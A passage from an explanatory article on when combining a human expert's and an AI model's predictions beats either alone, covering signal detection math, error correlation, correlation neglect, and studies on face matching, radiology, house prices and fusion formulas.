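Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, shows how much an ideal rule could gain. The radiologist forms an impression of how strongly each scan points to disease, and her impressions vary even among scans with the same diagnosis. Her sensitivity, written *d*, is the gap between her average impressions of diseased and healthy scans, measured in standard deviations of that variation.

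If half the scans show disease, the impressions follow a normal distribution and she draws the line halfway between the two averages, being right 88% of the time corresponds to a sensitivity of 2.35. The model's 90% corresponds to 2.56. The ideal rule for independent evidence adds the two impressions after weighting each by its sensitivity. The gap between diseased and healthy scans is then *d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>², and the standard deviation is the square root of the same number. Dividing one by the other gives a combined sensitivity of

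√(*d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>²).

For the hospital, this is 3.48, or an accuracy of 95.9%. That is well above the model's 90%, but it is below the ceiling of 98.8% because even the ideal rule sometimes picks the wrong answer when the human and the model disagree.

If the impressions are correlated among scans with the same diagnosis, the combined sensitivity is

√[(*d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>² − 2*r* *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *r*²)].

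This is the same result as for numerical estimates, with each standard deviation replaced by one divided by the sensitivity. The hospital's best possible accuracy falls to 93.7% at a correlation of 0.3, 92.3% at 0.5 and 90.4% at 0.8. Fusion can reach 93% only if the correlation is below about 0.39. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because impressions are usually more strongly correlated than the mistakes that result from them.

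The ideal rule requires knowing how reliable each party is. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* describes a simpler model, in which two people share only how confident they are, each relative to their own reliability. If their impressions are independent, their combined sensitivity is (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>)/√2, which beats the better person only if the other is at least 41% as sensitive. If their impressions have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for the same rule rises to 73%.

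### A test with faces

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested how similar a person and a machine have to be for equal weighting to work. They used existing data from 73 people: 27 forensic face examiners, 32 university students and 14 people who had attended a meeting on facial identification but had no training in it. Each participant had viewed 84 pairs of face photographs, half of the same person and half of two different people, for 30 seconds per pair, and rated each pair from 1 (sure it was the same person) to 5 (sure it was two different people).

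The researchers paired every participant with the same machine, a neural network that measures how similar two faces are. They converted its similarity scores to the range of the human ratings, then averaged the machine's score and the participant's rating for each pair of photographs. Participants did not see the machine's scores, and the machine did not use their ratings. The result can be different when people see the machine's answer and make the final decision. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports experiments in which a simulated face-recognition system made most participants more accurate, but the average participant did not achieve synergy with it.

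Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve). In this test, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a rating closer to "same" than a randomly chosen pair showing different people does, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the percentage of right answers, AUC doesn't depend on where someone sets the cutoff between "same" and "different".

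The machine alone had an AUC of 0.947, better than most of the participants. To test for synergy, the researchers calculated how much each participant's fused ratings improved on the better of the two. The benefit fell steadily as the gap in accuracy between person and machine grew (correlation −0.90), and it vanished at a gap of about 0.092. A person with an AUC as low as 0.855 could therefore still improve on the machine. Fusion with most people further behind than that gave a worse result than the machine alone. Everyone who was more accurate than the machine gained from fusion, but nobody was ahead of it by more than 0.092.

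Phillips and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern in doctors. Across more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by 140 doctors, combining independent judgments beat the best doctor in a group only when the doctors were similarly accurate.

They then tried selective fusion, which averages the two ratings if the gap is 0.092 or less and otherwise uses the machine's answer alone.

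| Arrangement (84 pairs of photographs) | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Machine fused with every participant | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.947 |

Fusing the machine's judgments with every participant's raised the average result, but for about a quarter of participants the fused result was worse than the machine's alone. Selective fusion replaced the weakest participants with the machine, so no result fell below 0.947. It also spared those participants the work, although everyone else still had to judge every pair.

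An organization would need to test its staff beforehand to know whom to include. The researchers also chose the limit of 0.092 because it gave the highest average for these 73 people, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller in a new group. When the researchers instead put the participants into the best possible human pairs, without the machine, the average AUC was 0.973, which was not significantly different from selective fusion.

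A second test used 184 people, 20 difficult pairs of photographs and a newer machine with an AUC of 0.958. Fusing the machine with everyone lowered the average AUC to 0.944, while selective fusion raised it to 0.975. The limit on the gap between person and machine was much wider than in the first test, at 0.188, so a person with an AUC of 0.770 could still help.

Phillips and colleagues explain the benefit by the gap in accuracy and don't report error correlations, but the formula for equally weighted evidence gives rough estimates. In the first test, a person at the limit was about 65% as sensitive as the machine. The benefit would vanish at that level if the correlation between their impressions were about 0.37. In the second test, the person at the limit was only about 43% as sensitive, which fits a correlation close to zero. These estimates assume that impressions are normally distributed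 and weighted equally relative to each party's reliability, whereas the researchers averaged raw ratings. The second limit is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 pairs of photographs. Still, a lower correlation would explain why much weaker participants could help in the second test.

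## Information that only one of them has

A radiologist and a model are less likely to make the same mistakes if they have different information. She may have talked to the patient, which can help her as knowing about a broken leg does in Meehl's example. The model may draw on more scans than she could read in a lifetime. If either adds nothing to what the other already has, no way of combining their predictions can produce synergy. Information here includes anything that only one of them can detect in a scan they both have.

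### The marginal value of the model

Amin and colleagues measure what a source adds by how much it reduces loss, which is a number for how bad the errors are, such as the squared error of an estimate. The value of a source is the loss that a decision-maker avoids by making the best possible use of it, compared with having no source at all. If *v*(*H*) is the value of the person's information and *v*(*H*, *A*) is the value of the person's and the AI's information together, the marginal value of the AI given the person is

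*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*H*, *A*) − *v*(*H*).

Suppose someone who guesses a tumor's width without any evidence has a mean squared error of 4. With the best use of the radiologist's information the error is 1.5, with the AI's it is 1.2, and with both it is 1. The AI's information alone reduces the error by 2.8, but its marginal value to the radiologist is only 0.5, because she already has much of the same information. The marginal value of her information to the AI is 0.2. Synergy is possible because both marginal values are above zero.

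A source's marginal value can also be larger than its value alone. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of people. A person and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their mistakes are independent. Out of a million people, 1,000 have the disease. Each source flags 700 of them, along with 9,990 healthy people, so one flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. 490 people with the disease and about 100 healthy people get both flags, so two flags mean an 83.1% chance.

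If doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to have the disease, neither source has any value alone, because neither ever leads to treatment. Together they lead to treatment for about 590 people, 490 of whom need it. But if the person and the AI always flag the same people, the chance of disease stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

Tests of the AI alone therefore don't show how much it will help a particular person. An AI that gets better at finding what an expert already sees will score higher on these tests without becoming much more useful to her.

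### A pool of shared evidence

To work out how much an AI adds, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of cues. Each cue is a separate and equally noisy piece of evidence about some quantity, such as the width of a tumor. The person has some of the cues and averages them, and the AI averages its own selection. An average of more cues has a higher precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error.

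The overlap, written λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the radiologist and the AI have ten cues each and five are the same, the overlap is one half. The AI's estimate *A* is then a mixture of the radiologist's estimate *H* and a new part *N*, whose error is unrelated to hers:

*A* = λ*H* + (1 − λ)*N*, so *N* = (*A* − λ*H*)/(1 − λ).

If she estimates 22 mm and the AI estimates 20 mm, the new part of the AI's estimate is 18 mm. The evidence they share has raised the AI's estimate toward hers, so the information only the AI has must indicate a tumor smaller than 20 mm.

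If τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> are the precisions of the person's and the AI's estimates, the precision of the new part is

(1 − λ)² / (1/τ<sub>A</sub> − λ²/τ<sub>H</sub>).

If each has ten cues and they share five, this comes to about 3.3 cues. The AI has five cues that she lacks, but she sees only the average of all ten, so she can't fully separate the new cues from the ones she already has.

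Someone who made perfect use of the information that only the AI has would never do worse with the AI than without it. The AI would help more if it were more accurate, and less if its information overlapped more with the person's or if the person were more expert.

Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing its cues at random from the same pool. If a radiologist already has 30% of the cues an AI could ever use, she will have about 30% of the AI's cues whether it has picked up a hundred or a thousand. The overlap changes if the AI gets access to a new kind of data, or if people start paying attention to different things.

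### Counting the same evidence twice

People rarely make perfect use of advice. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and some other common measures of loss,

realized gain = marginal value of the AI − penalty for misuse.

With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's actual estimate and the best estimate she could have made from the same information. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the AI makes her estimates less accurate.

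The kind of misuse they study is correlation neglect. The radiologist knows how accurate she and the AI are, but doesn't realize that they have some of the same cues, so when the AI agrees with her because of a shadow that both have noticed, she counts the shadow twice. Her expected squared error is

1/*T* + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/*T*², where *T* = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>.

Here τ<sub>0</sub> is the precision of what she would assume before seeing any evidence, for example that the tumor is the usual size. The first term is the error she would have if the AI's cues were all new to her. The second is the error added by the overlap between her cues and the AI's.

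Suppose all three precisions are 1 and the overlap is one half. The radiologist and the AI each have an expected error of 0.5 alone. Her error would fall to 0.429 if she used the AI perfectly. With correlation neglect it falls to 0.444, so she still achieves synergy but loses 22% of the possible gain. If the AI is only half as precise as she is and the overlap is 80%, perfect use would reduce her error to 0.493, but correlation neglect raises it to 0.528, which is worse than the 0.5 she would get without the AI.

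In general, an AI helps someone with correlation neglect only if its precision is above (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1). When the overlap is below one half, this threshold is negative, so any AI helps. The table shows the effect of increasing the AI's precision at each of the three levels of overlap that Amin and colleagues plot, with the person's precision and τ<sub>0</sub> both set to 1.

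| Overlap | Person alone is most accurate | Person with AI is most accurate | AI alone is most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | AI precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

At low overlap, even a weak AI produces synergy, which lasts until the AI is well ahead of the person. At middle overlap, a weak AI does harm, and synergy appears only while the two are fairly close in ability. At high overlap, synergy never appears. The person alone is best until the AI overtakes her, and then the AI alone is best. With these settings, synergy is impossible once the overlap reaches 75%.

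In all three patterns, the AI alone eventually does best. This happens only because the person misuses the AI by counting the shared evidence twice, since with perfect use the AI alone could never beat the two together. The result also depends on her repeating this mistake however long she works with the AI. Amin and colleagues point out that learning to use it better would delay the point at which the AI alone is best. The calculation also assumes that errors are normally distributed, that the AI outputs only a single number, and that the person makes no other mistake, although real people may also trust the AI too little or too much.

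### Adding trust, and a first measurement

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the same team's theory to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust as a second influence on behavior. It represents trust as a number β (beta) that multiplies the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. With complete correlation neglect, a weak AI can do harm only if the overlap is above 1 − β/2. This threshold is 50% for someone who gives the AI's evidence its full weight (β = 1) and 75% for someone who gives it half (β = 0.5).

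Too little trust therefore protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know. But it also makes them underuse the advice of a strong one, so the AI alone becomes the best choice at a lower level of capability (the yes-or-no equivalent of precision). At an overlap of 50%, the AI must be 1.62 times as capable as the person for this to happen with full trust, but only 1.41 times as capable with half that trust.

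Kong and colleagues then estimated overlap and trust from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning. They analyzed 2,199 answers from 315 workers who first answered alone, saw a response from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the AI.

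This was a large augmentation but not clear synergy. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% for Llama alone.

Double counting can't explain much of the shortfall, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The overlap was about 20% in math, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect, though they didn't show how aware workers were of the overlap. The larger problem was that workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the ideal weight.

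Some of this apparent distrust may have been reasonable. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts, but a worker saw only one response and couldn't know that record. They also simulated a rule that settled disagreements using that record and the worker's stated confidence. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, versus 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

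Overlap in information may matter more when people and AI look at the same image. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated those predictions as independent of what they already knew.

### Giving people or the AI something different

Amin and colleagues conclude that developers should train AI to predict what people miss. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of making a person and an AI more different: giving the person extra information, and training the AI to do well on cases that people find hard. In both experiments, participants recruited online gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer.

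In the first experiment, an AI predicted house prices from the street, city, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group of 53 people had the same facts, and another group of 48 also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. Each person estimated the prices of 15 houses.

The photograph reduced people's own average error from $251,282 to $200,510, but they were still much less accurate than the AI, whose error was $163,080. When they also saw the AI's estimate, their error fell to $148,009, significantly lower than the AI's. People who saw the AI's estimate but not the photograph had an error of $160,095, which was not a significant improvement on the AI.

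Hemmer and colleagues also calculated how much people could have gained by always choosing whichever estimate was closer to the actual price, their own or the AI's. The photograph raised this possible gain from $42,995 to $61,970 per house. People who saw it achieved $27,860 of that, but lost a net $12,789 because some of their final estimates were further off than the AI's, leaving an actual gain of $15,071. A company could remove people's advantage by giving the photographs to an AI that can use them.

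In the second experiment, people and an AI sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as airplanes and dogs. Hemmer and colleagues trained one AI in the ordinary way. They trained a second, complementary AI using people's answers as well as the correct ones, to steer its training toward the pictures that people tend to get wrong. A group of 76 people worked with the ordinary AI and a group of 68 with the complementary one, on the same 15 pictures. Each AI got four of the pictures wrong, but not the same four.

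| Experiment | Error of person alone | Error of AI alone | Error of person with AI | Possible gain over the AI | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, no photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 | $42,995 | $2,985 |
| House prices, with photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 | $61,970 | $15,071 |
| Pictures, ordinary AI | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 6.4 points | 1.9 points |
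| Pictures, complementary AI | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 24.8 points | 12.1 points |

The complementary AI was no more accurate than the ordinary one on these pictures, yet people who worked with it made about 40% fewer errors. In 20% of cases, the person and the ordinary AI were both wrong, compared with 2% for the person and the complementary AI. These figures imply that people's errors had a correlation of about 0.6 with the ordinary AI's errors and −0.3 with the complementary AI's. People were also good at telling when to rely on the complementary AI, perhaps because many of the pictures it got wrong were easy for them.

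The result shows how valuable different mistakes can be, but it doesn't show that this kind of training is worthwhile. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary AI was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary AI 26.66%. Hemmer and colleagues chose 15 pictures on which the two AIs were equally accurate but made different errors. A real user would have to accept the complementary AI's lower accuracy on other pictures.

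### Testing whether a person adds information

Before paying people to check a model's predictions, an organization might want to know whether those people have information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's doesn't show this, because a physician can know something important that the model doesn't and still be less accurate overall if she uses the rest of the evidence badly.

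*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that avoids this problem. The test pairs patients who are identical in every input the model uses, so no model with those inputs can distinguish them. If the physician has no further information about their outcomes either, swapping her decisions for the two patients should be as likely to improve accuracy as to reduce it. If swapping usually reduces accuracy, she must know something that isn't in the inputs.

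Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin level. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to the hospital within 30 days.

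By this measure, the score did slightly better than the physicians. The physicians admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who needed it, and were right 55% of the time. If they had admitted everyone with a score above 1, they would have admitted 80% of patients, including 98% of those who needed it, and been right 60% of the time.

Even so, the test showed that the physicians had extra information. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome, so swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors. In 42 of the 44, the physicians had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. If they had been guessing, they would have done so in about 22. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not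 part of the score.

There are two reasons for caution. First, a model with more inputs than these nine might capture what the physicians knew. Second, the decision to admit can affect the outcome, since a patient in the hospital may get a procedure that she would not have had at home, which makes the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues think their data largely avoid this problem, because a specialist usually decides on the procedure and the records show which discharged patients came back.

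### Finding the cases where a person can help

The test shows that physicians add something on average, but a hospital that wants to save their time also needs to know which patients to send to physicians. This is hard to learn from patients with identical inputs. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. When the inputs are X-rays, no two patients are identical.

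Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore use larger groups of patients who differ but look alike to a whole class of models. Within such a group, no model in the class makes predictions that vary with the outcome by more than a small amount. Formally, the covariance between the predictions and the outcome, a measure of how much they rise and fall together, is at most α (alpha) in size for every model in the class. If the person's predictions do vary with the outcome within the group, she has something to add there. Using her predictions then reduces the mean squared error, compared with any model in the class, by at least

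4 × (covariance between her predictions and the outcome)² − 2α.

For example, suppose that half the patients in a group are ill and no model in the class can tell which half, so α is zero. The best model in the class gives every patient a 50% chance of being ill, for a mean squared error of 0.25. If a radiologist flags 70% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones, the covariance between her flags and the outcome is 0.1. The formula then guarantees an improvement of 0.04. A rule that predicts a 70% chance of illness when she flags a patient and 30% when she doesn't reduces the error by exactly that amount, to 0.21.

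Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or completely collapsed lung. Across all 500 patients, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms reported atelectasis in 148 of the patients (29.6%). In this group, the first radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients who didn't have it, while the algorithms cleared none.

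The same radiologist also missed 16% of the patients in the group who did have atelectasis. The published rates correspond to 106 patients with atelectasis and 42 without, so she correctly cleared 18 patients and missed 17. That gave her 107 right answers, compared with 106 for the algorithms. The other two radiologists got 97 and 107 right. All three had information that the algorithms lacked, but replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would have added only one right answer for two of them and lost nine for the third.

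The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from interpreting the images differently from the model. In practice, they might know more about the patient and do better. But the "true" answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so any mistake that radiologists tend to share counted as correct.

### Information that doesn't change the decision

Even accurate extra information is useless for a decision if the decision would be the same without it. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) make this objection to tests like those of Alur and colleagues in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of disease, and a radiologist's reading would change this to 25% or 60%. If missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance is above one in six. The patient should then get treatment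 whatever the radiologist finds, so the reading has no value for this decision. If the two errors are equally bad, treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, and a reading that raised the chance to 60% would change the decision.

Shah and colleagues tested how much this matters on 500 chest X-rays. They compared an image classifier with five radiologists on five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The radiologists' readings greatly improved the predicted probabilities of disease. The researchers asked whether the readings that improved the predictions most also improved the decisions most.

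When both kinds of error were equally bad, the correlation averaged 0.48. When a missed disease was five times as bad, it was about zero. When a false alarm was five times as bad, treatment required a chance of disease above five in six, and the estimate from the model and the radiologist together was seldom that high. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's reading then had no estimated value for any decision. Even among the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, an average of 97% of readings would not have changed the decision.

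A hospital with little time for checking should therefore choose cases by how likely a radiologist's reading is to change the decision and how much benefit the change would bring. When Shah and colleagues ranked cases this way, the same number of readings produced more benefit than when they chose the cases where the model was most uncertain or where radiologists seemed to know most. This worked when readings often changed decisions, but when they rarely did, it was no better than choosing the cases where the model's estimate was closest to the treatment threshold.

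## Formulas that fuse two predictions

When a radiologist and a model have different information, a formula can combine their answers. Each judges the scan without seeing the other's answer, so the radiologist doesn't have to decide how far to trust the model. But someone has to choose the formula, and a bad one can be less accurate than either the radiologist or the model alone.

### Combining an answer with a probability

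*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) presents a method for fusing a person's answer with the probability a model gives to each possible answer. The method doesn't ask people how confident they are, because they find this hard to judge and it takes time.

The first step is to use past cases to estimate how often the person gives each answer for each true class. These rates form a table called a confusion matrix. For example, a radiologist might answer "healthy" on 20% of diseased scans and 90% of healthy ones.

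The second step is to calibrate the model. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a common correction is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. *T* is estimated from past cases, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. If the model gives a scan a 90% chance of disease and *T* is 2, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the calibrated chance is 75%.

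The third step is to multiply, for each class, the model's calibrated probability by how often the person gives her present answer when that class is the true one. Dividing each product by their total gives the final probabilities. If the radiologist answers "healthy" on this scan, the calculation is:

| | Disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| How often she answers "healthy" | 20% | 90% |
| Model's calibrated probability | 75% | 25% |
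| Product | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Product divided by the total (0.375) | 40% | 60% |

The fused answer is "healthy". Without calibration, the model's 90% would have led to a fused 67% chance of disease, and the answer would have been "disease". With these numbers, the fused answer differs from her "healthy" only when the model's calibrated chance of disease is above 82%, and from her "disease" only when it is below 11%.

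In general, if φ<sub>*ij*</sub> is how often the person answers *i* when the truth is *j*, and *m*<sub>*j*</sub> is the model's calibrated probability of *j*, the fused probability of *j* after she answers *i* is

φ<sub>*ij*</sub>*m*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> φ<sub>*ik*</sub>*m*<sub>*k*</sub>.

This is Bayes' rule with one added assumption: among cases with the same true answer, the person's answer is unrelated to the model's probabilities.

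Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, using one online worker's answer for each. They fitted the formula on 5,000 photographs and tested it on 3,000 others. The table shows error rates for four image classifiers.

| Classifier | Person alone | Model alone | Fusion of the two answers only | Fusion with raw probabilities | Fusion with calibrated probabilities |
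|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 4.62% | 11.28% | 4.70% | 4.40% | 3.83% |
| ResNet-164 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 4.71% | 3.05% | 2.78% |
| PreResNet-164 | 4.62% | 5.00% | 4.36% | 2.90% | 2.43% |
| DenseNet | 4.62% | 3.25% | 3.39% | 2.22% | 2.01% |

Fusing human answers with the model's calibrated probabilities achieved synergy with all four classifiers, including one that made more than twice as many errors as the people did. Fusing only the human's answer and the model's answer achieved synergy with just one classifier, because that method leaves out the model's confidence in its answer for each photograph.

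Kerrigan and colleagues also changed a classifier's confidence without changing any of its answers. Making it underconfident moved the fused error rate toward the person's, while making it overconfident moved the rate toward the classifier's own. Two equally accurate models can therefore produce different error rates when fused with the same person's predictions.

The method beat both the person and the model with as few as ten labeled photographs. It needs so few because it starts from a reasonable guess that the person is about as accurate as the model and that the model is overconfident. Ten photographs can adjust this guess slightly, but they are too few to show which categories a particular person tends to confuse.

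### When the model already knows what the person knows

The independence assumption nearly held for the small photographs. It held less well for a second set of distorted images, especially the most distorted ones.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows why better models make this problem worse. Suppose the model already makes the best possible use of everything the radiologist sees, and gives a 75% chance of disease. Her answer then adds nothing, so the chance should stay at 75% whatever she says. But if she answers "healthy", the formula lowers it to 40% and reports "healthy", the less likely answer. The formula has counted the same evidence twice, which is also why people misuse advice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the fused probabilities become more miscalibrated as the model approaches the best possible predictor, and they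 found the same pattern in experiments on distorted images.

They also show that the formula loses information about how confident the person is. It treats a radiologist who is 55% sure of disease the same as one who is 99% sure when both answer "disease".

### Adding the person's confidence

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses the person's confidence and allows for correlation between the person's and the classifier's predictions. It assumes that each has a hidden score for every possible label of an image, and that the true label usually scores higher than the others. Their scores for the same label can be correlated. The classifier's probabilities come directly from its scores, while the person's scores produce one answer and a confidence rating of low, medium or high, with some randomness. The method uses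 images with known labels to estimate how well each party's scores distinguish the true label and how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. It then infers the most probable label for a new image from both parties' answers.

The experiment used 1,200 images in 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, each at four levels of distortion. The 145 participants gave 28,997 answers, at least six for each of the 4,800 distorted images. Steyvers and colleagues paired these answers with those of five classifiers, each with four different amounts of retraining on distorted images. On the most distorted images, the fused answers were right 74.8% of the time. Leaving out the people's confidence lowered accuracy to 73.8%, and leaving out the classifiers' confidence lowered it to 70.1%.

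Steyvers and colleagues define "complementarity" more strictly than synergy, requiring a person and a classifier together to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. This standard suits a hospital that already pays for two readings of each scan and is considering replacing one reader with a model.

A mixed pair has the advantage that its members are less alike. The estimated correlation was about 0.33 between a person and a classifier, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two classifiers. The combined sensitivity of the mixed pair follows the formula given earlier for correlated impressions. For two people who each have sensitivity *d* and whose scores have correlation *r*, that formula becomes

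*d*√[2/(1 + *r*)],

and the same holds for two classifiers. The mixed pair wins if its combined sensitivity is higher than that of both other pairs.

With the estimated correlations, the combination beats both the person and the classifier only if the person is at least 72% as sensitive as a more accurate classifier, or the classifier is at least 79% as sensitive as a more accurate person. With 16 categories, the person must be right on about 57% of images if the classifier is right on 80%, and the classifier must be right on about 64% if the person is right on 80%. These minimums would fall to about 30% and 36% if the person's and the classifier's scores were uncorrelated, so the gap in accuracy could still be too wide.

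### Later tests

The early studies by Kerrigan and Steyvers used image classifiers designed between about 2012 and 2017. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025), Yáñez, Luo and colleagues tested a simpler formula on the same distorted images. The formula multiplies each party's answer by its confidence and a weight, then adds the results. The weights are learned with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The formula takes seconds to run and was more accurate than the Bayesian method on the least distorted images. On the most distorted images, adding a person improved every classifier and every pair of classifiers.

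Yáñez and colleagues then tried a task on which language models outperform experts. Neuroscientists and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 chose which of two versions of a research abstract had the real results. Adding a person again improved every model and every group of models, but it didn't always help when the formula ignored confidence.

But Yáñez and colleagues left out the models that did best on this task, because a far better model might leave people with nothing to add. Their results therefore apply only to models somewhat better than the experts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a 2026 forecasting tournament on new ventures, no fusion of a person's forecasts with a language model's beat the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its own. Fusing Gemini's forecasts with those of the best human expert gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes. Adding weaker forecasters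 to strong ones generally made the forecasts worse.

### Why performance has to vary across cases

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) work out when a weighted combination can achieve synergy. They divide cases into kinds narrow enough that the person and the algorithm each have a single error rate on each kind. The combined error on each kind is a weighted average of these two rates. The weight can differ between kinds but depends only on the two error rates.

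Synergy is then impossible in three situations:

- The person's error and the algorithm's error are each the same on every kind of case.
- One party is at least as good as the other on every kind.
- The weight is the same on every kind.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor and an algorithm that each grade disease severity from 0 to 5. There are two equally common kinds of patient. On average, the doctor is off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.50.

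| Example | First kind: doctor, algorithm | Second kind: doctor, algorithm | Weight on doctor: first, second kind | Average combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on the weaker party | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| More weight on the stronger party | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, more varied errors | 1.15, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |
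| Both do worse on the first kind | 1.48, 0.53 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the second example, putting more weight on the stronger party does not produce synergy, because the doctor is only slightly better than the algorithm on the second kind of patient. In the third example, the same weights produce synergy because each party is much better than the other on some kind of patient. The fourth example shows that synergy is possible even if the same patients are harder for both.

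If the algorithm has the lower average error, the general condition is

(*H* − *A*) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with (*a* − *h*).

Here *H* and *A* are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, and *h* and *a* are their errors on one kind of case. The left side is the error added by giving weight to whichever of the two is worse on average. The right side is the reduction in error from giving it more weight where it is better. In the third example, the added error is 0.125 and the reduction is 0.175, so the combined error is 0.05 below the algorithm's. In the second, the reduction is only 0.100.

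The plain average of two tumor measurements described earlier can be more accurate than either one, even though its fixed weight makes the covariance zero, because numerical errors can cancel. If one estimate is 2 mm too high and the other 2 mm too low, their average is exactly right. Donahue and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the combined error always lies between the two separate errors. Their assumption suits yes-or-no decisions better, because there is no intermediate answer between "disease" and "healthy".

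Under the same assumption, a combination that achieves synergy can't improve on the doctor for every kind of patient. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every kind, which rules synergy out. In the third example, the average error on the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the combination. If the kinds correspond to groups such as men and women, predictions could become less accurate for one group while overall accuracy improves.

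### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a hospital knows that its radiologist and its model are both perfectly calibrated, but has never compared their predictions on the same scans. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the hospital can't safely average the two probabilities or follow whichever party is more confident.

Their theorem covers fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer. They call a rule reliable if, for every possible set of cases and calibrated parties, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party. The theorem states that, as long as all the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, each reliable rule always gives the answer that one fixed party considers more likely. When that party's probability is exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same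 answer, whatever the others predict.

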